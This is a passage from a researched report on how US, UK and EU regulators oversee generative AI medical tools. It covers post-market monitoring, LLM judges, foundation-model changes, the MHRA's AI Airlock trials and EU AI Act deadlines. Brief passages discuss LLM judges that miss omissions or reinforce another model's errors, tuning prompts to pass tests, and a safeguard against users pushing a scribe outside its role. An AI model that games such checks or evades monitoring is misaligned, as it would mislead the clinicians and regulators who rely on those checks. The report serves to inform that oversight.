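The FDA describes three ways to monitor a device once patients are using it: re-benchmarking against thresholds set in advance, having clinicians review a sample of real inputs and outputs, and monitoring for drift (Applied Clinical Trials, *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). Each would detect different faults in the chatbot.

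Suppose the chatbot recognised 97% of the test emergencies before sale but only 91% when the maker later repeated the test. The maker then knows that the software has changed, even if no patient has complained. But repeating the old cases can't detect poor advice about a drug that came out last month.

Independent clinicians could find that problem by reading a random sample of real conversations. If the chatbot has 50,000 conversations a month, the earlier sampling formula shows that clinicians would need to read about 1,140 of them each month to have a good chance of noticing a rise in serious errors from 2% to 4%. At five minutes each, that would take 95 hours, which a company of any size could afford. But the reviewers would see only what the patient typed. If she never mentioned the black stools and the chatbot never asked about them, the reviewers would have to notice that it should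 have asked.

Drift monitoring can use signals that are easier to collect, such as the share of conversations that end with advice to seek emergency care. A fall from 4% to 2% might mean that the chatbot has become less likely to recommend emergency care for the same symptoms, or that healthier patients have started using it. To find out which, the maker would need to benchmark the chatbot again or read more conversations.

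These methods were familiar before the paper, but a duty to use them routinely would be new for many makers. The FDA has not decided how often makers should use them or how large a decline should force a maker to act.

### Could software do the checking?

The FDA asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of the monitoring, and recognises that someone would have to evaluate those agents too. For testing before sale, its requirement that scorers be independent "would still be applicable when the expert adjudicator is itself an LLM", according to the passage that Innolitics quotes.

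Innolitics takes this to mean that the FDA would accept an LLM judge if it is independent and qualified. That may be right, but the quoted sentence only adds a condition and doesn't specify how accurate a judge must be or which errors it may check for. Innolitics is a consultancy that builds such judges for clients, so it gains if the FDA accepts them. For example, it suggests having people label 1,000 reports to set up a judge, when they might otherwise have had to label 10,000. In 2024, it proposed to the FDA that engineers and radiologists audit the judge and that a second AI model also check the judge's work.

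Independence makes shared mistakes less likely, but LLM judges will still be weak at spotting omissions. For the blood pressure chatbot, an omitted question or warning is the most dangerous failure.

This is easier to fix in a narrow product. Clinicians could list the warning signs that the chatbot must ask every dizzy patient about, and software could check each conversation against the list. The check would still miss any danger the clinicians had not thought of. *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare* (2025) points out that human experts can pick up subtle cues that are hard to capture with automated measures, which is a good reason to have experts keep reading a random sample of conversations.

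Timing matters more for the chatbot than for a scribe, because no clinician approves the chatbot's advice before the patient acts on it. An overnight check would come too late for a bleeding patient the chatbot had told to stay home. A supervisory agent could hold back such a reply, but it would also delay some sound advice.

### When the model underneath changes

The chatbot's maker may reword its instructions, or the foundation model's developer may replace the model without being asked. The FDA is considering a range of controls for such changes, from requiring the maker only to document the change in its own quality records to requiring the FDA's authorisation first. A new greeting would presumably fall near the lenient end of this range and a new foundation model near the strict end.

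After a change, the maker would rerun the tests from before sale and compare the results with the original ones. A predetermined change control plan could cover some changes in advance, but Hall Render notes that it may be difficult to specify changes to generative tools precisely enough. The plan could specify the tests instead. Yujan Shrestha of Innolitics described such plans at the 2024 meeting as "test-driven development, but you're getting your tests pre-approved".

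This would let the maker adopt a better model quickly, but it relies heavily on the tests. A company could tune its instructions to the tests, just as it could to an LLM judge. Holding back some test cases, or having an outside organisation keep them, would reduce this problem.

A maker also has to know when a change happens. Innolitics proposes rerunning a test every night to catch unannounced changes to a foundation model. The FDA asks about contracts and technical controls as well. The chatbot's maker could, for instance, pay to stay on a fixed version of the model and require 60 days' warning before the developer withdraws it.

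The agency's other idea is a voluntary master file for foundation models. The developer would give the FDA confidential details such as the model's design, the origin of its training data, its known failures and the developer's commitments to announce updates. With the developer's permission, a device maker could refer to the file in its own application without seeing those details. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer, compared this in MedTech Dive to a gel capsule supplier disclosing its ingredients to the FDA but not to the drug company.

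A master file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the chatbot's maker would still have to prove that its own product is safe. The FDA concedes that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" the details a master file would contain. A developer with a billion ordinary users may see little reason to prepare one for a few medical customers, unless those customers can choose a competitor that has one.

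### Less certainty before sale, more monitoring afterwards

On page 19 of the paper, the FDA raises the possibility of accepting "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks in return for more monitoring after sale. Innolitics considers this the most important idea in the paper. Shrestha had proposed a similar trade at the 2024 meeting.

The case for monitoring after sale is that a study before sale tests one version of a device on one group of patients, often months before launch. By the time a chatbot reaches patients, its foundation model may be two versions newer. Monitoring tracks the software people are using and can find problems nobody predicted. Innolitics also argues that expensive studies can bankrupt a company before it sells anything. Delay also harms patients if the device would have helped them.

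The main objection to accepting more uncertainty before sale is that monitoring after sale finds errors only once patients have received them. Suppose clinicians check 300 of the chatbot's test conversations before sale and find no dangerous advice. By the 3/n rule, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, or 500 dangerous answers a month among 50,000 conversations. If they check 3,000 and again find none, the limit falls to about 50 a month, so relying on the smaller check means accepting the possibility of about 450 more dangerous answers each month.

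Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how long a fault would last. As a rough guide, earlier release does more good than harm if

patients helped per month × months saved > chance of a serious fault × patients injured per month × months until someone fixes it

Suppose, with invented figures, that the chatbot would prevent 20 injuries a month and that skipping a large study brings it to market 12 months earlier, preventing 240 injuries. Suppose also that there is a one in four chance of a serious fault that the study would have found, and that this fault would injure 50 patients a month. If monitoring leads to a fix within 3 months, the expected harm is about 38 injuries. If the fault lasts two years, the expected harm is 300 injuries, and the large study would have been the better choice.

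That makes enforcement the central question. Before sale, the FDA can withhold authorisation. Afterwards, it has to learn about a fault and act against a product that patients already use and a company that depends on the income. The agency's current event reports are a poor way to detect that a device has become less accurate. Kayla Cristales, a lawyer, told MedTech Dive that the FDA may rely heavily on companies to provide updates. A company that samples its own outputs has little financial reason to look hard for errors, so the FDA's suggestion of using independent clinicians is important.

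Lenz thinks the ideas for monitoring may require new legal powers, while those for testing before sale appear to fit existing processes. Current quality rules require a maker to recheck its device after a design change, but a generative tool could get worse without one. The FDA may already be able to require some monitoring. At the 2024 meeting, FDA official Jessica Paulsen explained that the agency can create a new type of device with "special controls", which are binding conditions for that type. Her example was sepsis software, whose controls include a plan for monitoring its performance after sale. The FDA could do the same for a blood pressure chatbot, although the controls would bind only its maker.

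The FDA may also decide not to accept less evidence before sale in exchange for more data afterward. Its existing guidance on weighing benefits and risks already allows data from after sale to settle some remaining questions about a device's effectiveness, but in Lenz's experience, the agency has been reluctant to use that option.

A gradual release would reduce the danger. Steven Posnack, a participant in the 2024 meeting, suggested a "prescale" phase in which a device is tested on a limited scale before national release. If the chatbot's maker limited it to 1,000 conversations a month for three months and had clinicians read them all, a 1% rate of dangerous advice would produce about 30 dangerous answers, compared with about 1,500 in a full launch over the same period. The limited release would also show how real patients respond, which shadow deployment can't. It would delay most of the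 maker's income by three months, a much smaller burden than a year-long study.

### Who should do the monitoring?

In October 2026, groups representing healthcare providers urged the FDA to hold developers responsible for the safety and performance of generative devices. They argued that a tool's maker is best equipped to evaluate it (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The AMA called for oversight that matches the risk and still supports responsible innovation.

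Makers have advantages in monitoring because they control the software, can see its logs and can correct a fault for every hospital at once. Many hospitals lack the staff to do this work. Robert Califf, then the FDA's commissioner, said in 2024 that he did not believe any US health system could validate an AI algorithm once it was in clinical use. At the advisory committee meeting, Thomas Maddox warned that heavy monitoring duties could keep smaller and rural hospitals from using AI tools.

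Some hospital leaders have nevertheless accepted a share of the responsibility. Christopher Longhurst of UC San Diego told the committee that health systems should test and monitor tools locally, and he wanted the FDA to have more power to require surveillance. Keith Dreyer of Mass General Brigham suggested duties for "deployers", the organisations that use a device. His hospital system has 2,000 scanners, no two alike, so a maker's average result may be of little use in predicting how its software performs on any one of them.

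A committee member asked Dreyer whether poor results at one hospital should lead to a recall everywhere. A national recall would take the tool away from hospitals where it works, but leaving the matter to one hospital might hide a fault that others share. Someone would have to compare results across sites. Al-Faruque (2025), in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA’s regulatory approach to generative AI*, reports that the American College of Radiology has asked for such comparisons and for site-specific monitoring requirements, and that it suggests using existing registries.

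Neither the chatbot's maker nor the patient's hospital can monitor the chatbot alone. The maker has a record of the chatbot telling her to stay at home, and the hospital has a record of her arriving by ambulance the next day. Unless they combine these records, neither has reason to suspect a problem. A rule that made only the maker responsible would therefore also need to give it a way to learn what happened to patients, while protecting their privacy.

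The FDA's powers favour the providers' position. Sonja Fulmer, an FDA official, told the committee that manufacturers are the ones the agency oversees, though it wanted to hear about shared responsibility. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, similarly told MedTech Dive that vendors should supply products that keep working well, which is "not always happening", and that hospitals should vet tools and use them responsibly.

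### Existing rules, a licence or stricter approval

AdvaMed, a trade association for device makers, argued after the 2024 meeting that the FDA's current framework is probably sufficient. It said makers already have to show how they control variation in a device's output, and regulators should understand the risks of particular uses before adding rules. AdvaMed also opposed outside testing laboratories, which it thought might duplicate the FDA's work and lack the context to judge a product. Companies and inspectors already know the existing rules, but these rules leave the details of monitoring to each maker, so two makers could both comply while one monitors far more closely than the other.

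Others would treat clinical AI more like a clinician. Bakul Patel of Google and David Blumenthal of Harvard propose that a generative tool should pass certification exams, work under expert supervision as a trainee doctor does, and be reassessed regularly. Craven reports that they would have either the FDA or a new public-private national board certify the tools, with the power to withdraw a certificate. Bressman and colleagues have also argued for licensing, as have Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel with a co-author named Bergman, though Wachter and Emanuel disagree about how soon AI should work without doctors.

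The FDA cites this work in its paper and borrows the idea of examining skills, but it would keep generative tools within device law. The chatbot's maker would therefore seek authorisation for a stated use and report changes to it. Under a licence, the chatbot's scope of practice might widen as it gained supervised experience, and a board could suspend it.

Licensing suits software that handles many kinds of problem, because nobody could clear each use separately. A licensing board could also stop every copy of a dangerous tool at once. But exams may predict less about software than about people. A doctor who passes is unlikely to change her advice because of an irrelevant detail in the patient's story, while the language models in one of the earlier studies did worse after irrelevant changes to the story.

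States license doctors, and the FDA does not regulate the practice of medicine. Some lawyers question the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. Patel and Blumenthal avoid part of this legal problem by describing their plan as an oversight mechanism and "not a regulatory scheme", but a voluntary certificate would do little to restrain a careless company.

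Patient advocates have asked for more protection than either plan would provide. Robert Steinbrook of Public Citizen told the 2024 committee that some generative devices should automatically belong to Class III, the FDA's highest-risk class, or go through new, stricter approval routes. His proposal is nearly the opposite of accepting more uncertainty before sale, and it would probably require a clinical study of the blood pressure chatbot before launch.

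Grace Cordovano, a patient advocate, asked for a clear way for patients to report errors in AI outputs and for someone to be responsible for responding. This would be especially useful for the chatbot, because no one else sees its advice before the patient acts on it. Patients may not recognise a wrong answer at the time, but they could still report a hospital stay a week later.

Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that he wants more oversight of AI companions and chatbots, even when companies don't market them for health. A patient who feels dizzy can ask a general chatbot about it instead of using a specialised one. If the FDA made specialised products much slower or more expensive to launch, more patients might rely on general chatbots, which the agency doesn't monitor.

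## What do British and European regulators require?

A scribe that only drafts notes may fall outside medical device law in Britain and the European Union, as it does in the United States. The National Health Service (NHS) in England still expects clinicians to approve every draft and hospitals to audit their notes. The EU's AI Act will require human oversight and logging for many AI medical devices, but lawmakers have postponed those requirements until August 2028.

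### What the NHS expects of hospitals

NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* covers what a hospital or general practice should do before and after it adopts a scribe. Before adoption, the organisation should appoint a clinical safety officer and write a safety case, a hazard log and a monitoring plan. The supplier needs its own safety case. NHS safety requirements apply to all digital products, so a scribe must meet them even if it is not legally a medical device. Pilots must also comply and can last at most four months.

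Once the scribe is in use, users have to review and approve each output before anyone acts on it. The hospital should also audit notes, review incident reports and compare the maker's performance figures with its own. NHS England wants hospitals to collect and analyse this data independently of the maker. In the United States, hospitals can choose whether to do any of this.

Each English hospital defines its own accuracy measures, so one might audit 20 notes a month and another 1,000. By the earlier sampling formula, even 1,000 notes would be slightly too few to reliably detect a rise in serious errors from 2% to 4%.

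### When a scribe counts as a medical device

NHS England and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, currently disagree about when AI scribing software counts as a medical device. NHS England says that software that only transcribes is probably not a device, because users can easily check a transcript, but that software that uses generative AI to summarise "likely would qualify as a medical device". *AI-Enabled Ambient Scribing in Healthcare*, by Sinclair McAusland, describes the MHRA as holding the same position in 2025.

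The MHRA has since published its own guidance on these tools. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* quotes the MHRA as stating that products intended solely to transcribe, summarise conversations, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review are "not regulated as medical devices under the ...".

The MHRA's newer guidance should carry more weight on legal status, since the agency enforces device law. But to join NHS England's register of scribe suppliers, a maker must still register its product with the MHRA as at least a Class I device, the lowest-risk class. Makers may therefore have to register scribes that the MHRA would not regulate as devices. NHS England plans further guidance through 2026 and 2027, which could resolve the conflict.

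Class I registration involves little outside scrutiny. Makers certify these devices themselves, and NHS England checks only that suppliers have completed their entries in the register. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an expert body that the MHRA set up, concluded in September 2026 that some of these products may need more oversight before anyone uses them.

A scribe can also produce content outside its registered purpose, such as a diagnosis that nobody made. Tortus, whose scribe is a self-certified Class I device, measured this in the AI Airlock, a programme in which companies and the MHRA test regulatory problems on real products. Signs of out-of-scope content appeared in about 39% of real-world notes without active safeguards and 20% with them, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026).

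In the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026), Tortus reports that a safeguard that removes fabricated content cut the share of text passages with out-of-scope content in real notes from 2.9% to 1.3%. Another safeguard, which blocks users' attempts to make the software act outside its role, worked in simulated tests but made no significant difference in real use, where users rarely made such attempts.

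### What British makers must monitor after sale

Stricter post-market surveillance rules for medical devices took effect in Great Britain on 16 June 2025, according to iatroX's *AI Airlock, MHRA & clinicians*. Manufacturers must monitor their devices continuously and report serious incidents. Northern Ireland follows EU device law.

The MHRA acknowledges that the rules fit AI poorly. They assume that a change in performance is distinct and detectable, and regulators usually act after an identifiable incident, so a gradual decline may go unnoticed, as with American event reports. The MHRA also says it is unclear what makers should monitor, how often, and which signals should count as a meaningful change. Makers of scribes that are not devices don't have to follow these rules.

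A trial in the Airlock's pilot phase showed that monitoring can cover users as well as software. The company Newton's Tree ran a live dashboard at two hospital sites, where testers reviewed 180 reports. According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025), the dashboard revealed a pattern of clinicians at one site relying too heavily on the AI. Fatigue, time pressure, distraction and inexperience contributed to this.

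The rules may become stricter. The Commission recommended continuous real-world monitoring and stronger enforcement powers, according to the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026). It also proposed staged authorisation, in which a new tool would start under close supervision. HTN reports that the Commission wants contracts to divide responsibilities clearly, so that frontline staff are not "left carrying the full weight" of them after deployment. The government has not yet published its formal response.

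### The MHRA's test of an LLM judge

In the Airlock's pilot phase, Philips tested whether an LLM judge could check the "impression", the short summary at the end of a radiology report. A language model wrote 4,000 synthetic reports based on the format of real ones from a US hospital. A model then wrote impressions for real and synthetic reports. The judge scored each impression from 0 to 10 on four qualities and explained its scores.

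Two radiologists reviewed 70 pairs of reports and impressions. They scored each pair themselves and stated whether they agreed with the judge's scores, giving 140 decisions for each quality.

| Quality | What the judge had to assess | Radiologists agreed with the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Is the impression easy to understand? | 117 of 140 (84%) |
| Groundedness | Do the findings support what it states? | 109 of 140 (78%) |
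| Accuracy | Does it reflect the findings correctly? | 105 of 140 (75%) |
| Completeness | Does it include everything important? | 91 of 140 (65%) |

Agreement was lowest on completeness, which fits the evidence that LLM judges are poor at detecting omissions. The radiologists could see the scores they were accepting or rejecting, which may have made them more likely to agree. Their own scores agreed only fairly well with each other, and the MHRA concluded that a scale with three or five levels would work better.

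The judge tended to score an omission as a failure of groundedness. Suppose an impression leaves out a lung nodule, but everything it states is true. The radiologists would lower its completeness score, while the judge might lower its groundedness score. A hospital that used groundedness to track fabrications could mistake a rise in omissions for a rise in fabrications. It might respond by telling the software to include less, which would make the omissions worse.

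The judge also tended to give high scores, often 9, and scored impressions higher for containing recommendations, even inappropriate ones. Some impressions recommended surgery, which the radiologists considered beyond what a radiologist would normally suggest.

Philips planted errors, such as swapping left and right, in 20 real and 20 synthetic reports to test whether the judge would detect them. The published results don't include a detection rate for these errors.

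The MHRA called the results promising but warned of "circularity", meaning that one language model may reinforce another's errors instead of checking them independently. It recommended more research and independent validation standards. The pilot report is not formal guidance.

In the second phase, NHS England tested a tool that summarises hospital stays, and the MHRA reported that an LLM judge was insufficient as the only form of assurance. Automated scores could support monitoring, but clinicians still had to calibrate them. In this test, a new prompt or foundation model could go live only after it met set limits on measures such as fabrication and completeness and a person approved it.

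The MHRA did not treat clinicians' review as a reliable safeguard either. It warned that clinicians may check a tool's output less carefully as they come to trust it, and suggested monitoring how long they spend reviewing and how much they edit.

The pilot also tested SmartGuideline, a decision-support tool that draws its answers from British clinical guidelines to prevent fabrications. It produced no fabrications in 436 answers, while ChatGPT-4o produced 23 in the same number. By the 3/n rule, SmartGuideline's true fabrication rate could still be as high as 0.7%. An earlier version had failed to answer 8.5% of questions, so the MHRA recommended checking whether a safeguard against fabrications increases other errors.

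### Two sets of rules in the European Union

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis or treatment. Software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is usually at least Class IIa, so an independent organisation called a notified body has to assess it. Software that only stores or transmits records is not a medical device.

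The regulation has no specific rule for scribes. As in American law, scribes only partly fit the exclusion for record-keeping software, and doctors later use the notes to choose treatments. A regulator could therefore reasonably decide either that the exclusion covers a scribe or that it doesn't.

That classification also affects which AI Act duties apply. The Act treats an AI medical device as high-risk only if device law requires a notified body to assess it. The Act's high-risk duties would not normally apply to a scribe that is a Class I device, or not a device at all. The European Commission has published draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

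For a high-risk decision-support tool, the duties under the two laws start at different times:

| Duty | Who has it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance plan, safety reports and incident reports | Maker | Now, under device law |
| Measures to improve staff's understanding of AI | Maker and hospital | Now, under the AI Act |
| Design that allows human oversight | Maker | 2 August 2028 |
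| Trained people assigned to oversee the tool | Hospital | 2 August 2028 |
| Automatic logs, kept for at least six months | Maker and hospital | 2 August 2028 |
| Monitoring of performance throughout the tool's life | Maker | In practice, 2 August 2028 |

An amendment to the EU AI Act that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the main compliance date for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. National Law Review lists medical devices among these products. Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, have an earlier deadline of 2 December 2027. National authorities gained enforcement powers in August 2026, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), but they can't yet enforce the postponed duties.

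The last row of the table needs some explanation. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain the oversight and logging duties. The monitoring duty is in another chapter, but it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems are among those postponed. The monitoring duty should therefore have no practical effect on medical devices until 2028.

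Once the duties apply, makers can combine the AI Act's monitoring with the surveillance that device law already requires. Device law requires them to report serious incidents and significant increases in less serious ones. The AI Act adds a duty to collect and analyse performance data throughout the tool's life, even if nobody reports an injury. This duty is closer to the regular sampling that can reveal drift, but the Act does not set a sample size or an acceptable error rate.

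Logs could make that sampling easier, especially if they include software versions, transcripts and drafts. The Act requires logs to support monitoring but doesn't specify whether they must include the full text, and privacy law discourages keeping more patient data than necessary.

Tools already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. The Act does not specify whether replacing a foundation model would count as a significant change. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most high-risk duties would not apply directly.

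### How the three systems compare

| Question | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does device law cover a scribe that only drafts notes? | Generally no | No, according to the MHRA; NHS England says probably yes | Unsettled; depends on its intended purpose |
| Do the rules assume that a person reviews each output? | For notes, yes; for decision support, the clinician must be able to review the basis | Yes for scribes | No; people must be able to oversee and override a high-risk tool |
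| Does automated checking count towards compliance? | The FDA has asked for comments but set no policy | It can support monitoring but is not enough alone, according to sandbox findings | No specific standard |

If an AI scribe wrongly lists a blood pressure tablet and the patient faints, an English hospital should record the event in its incident system, which feeds a national safety database. This applies whether or not the scribe is a medical device. If it is, the hospital should also report the problem to the MHRA, and the maker must by law monitor the scribe. American device rules impose no such duties for a scribe that only drafts notes. In the EU, the maker's duties would depend on how regulators classify the scribe.

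The American and British exemptions for scribes rely on a clinician reviewing the note, but neither requires evidence that the clinician catches errors. The AI Act is more flexible about when people review outputs. A hospital could argue that checking a sample and stopping a faulty tool is enough oversight for some uses, but regulators have not confirmed this. The Act also requires makers to help users stay aware of automation bias, though wrong advice still misled the trained physicians in the 2025 diagnostic trial.

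A maker could include an LLM judge in its monitoring plan under any of the three regulatory systems. The MHRA's findings favour combining the judge with clinicians who check and calibrate its results. But none of the regulators has specified how many outputs clinicians must label, what detection rate the judge must reach, or whether it may run on the same foundation model as the tool it checks.
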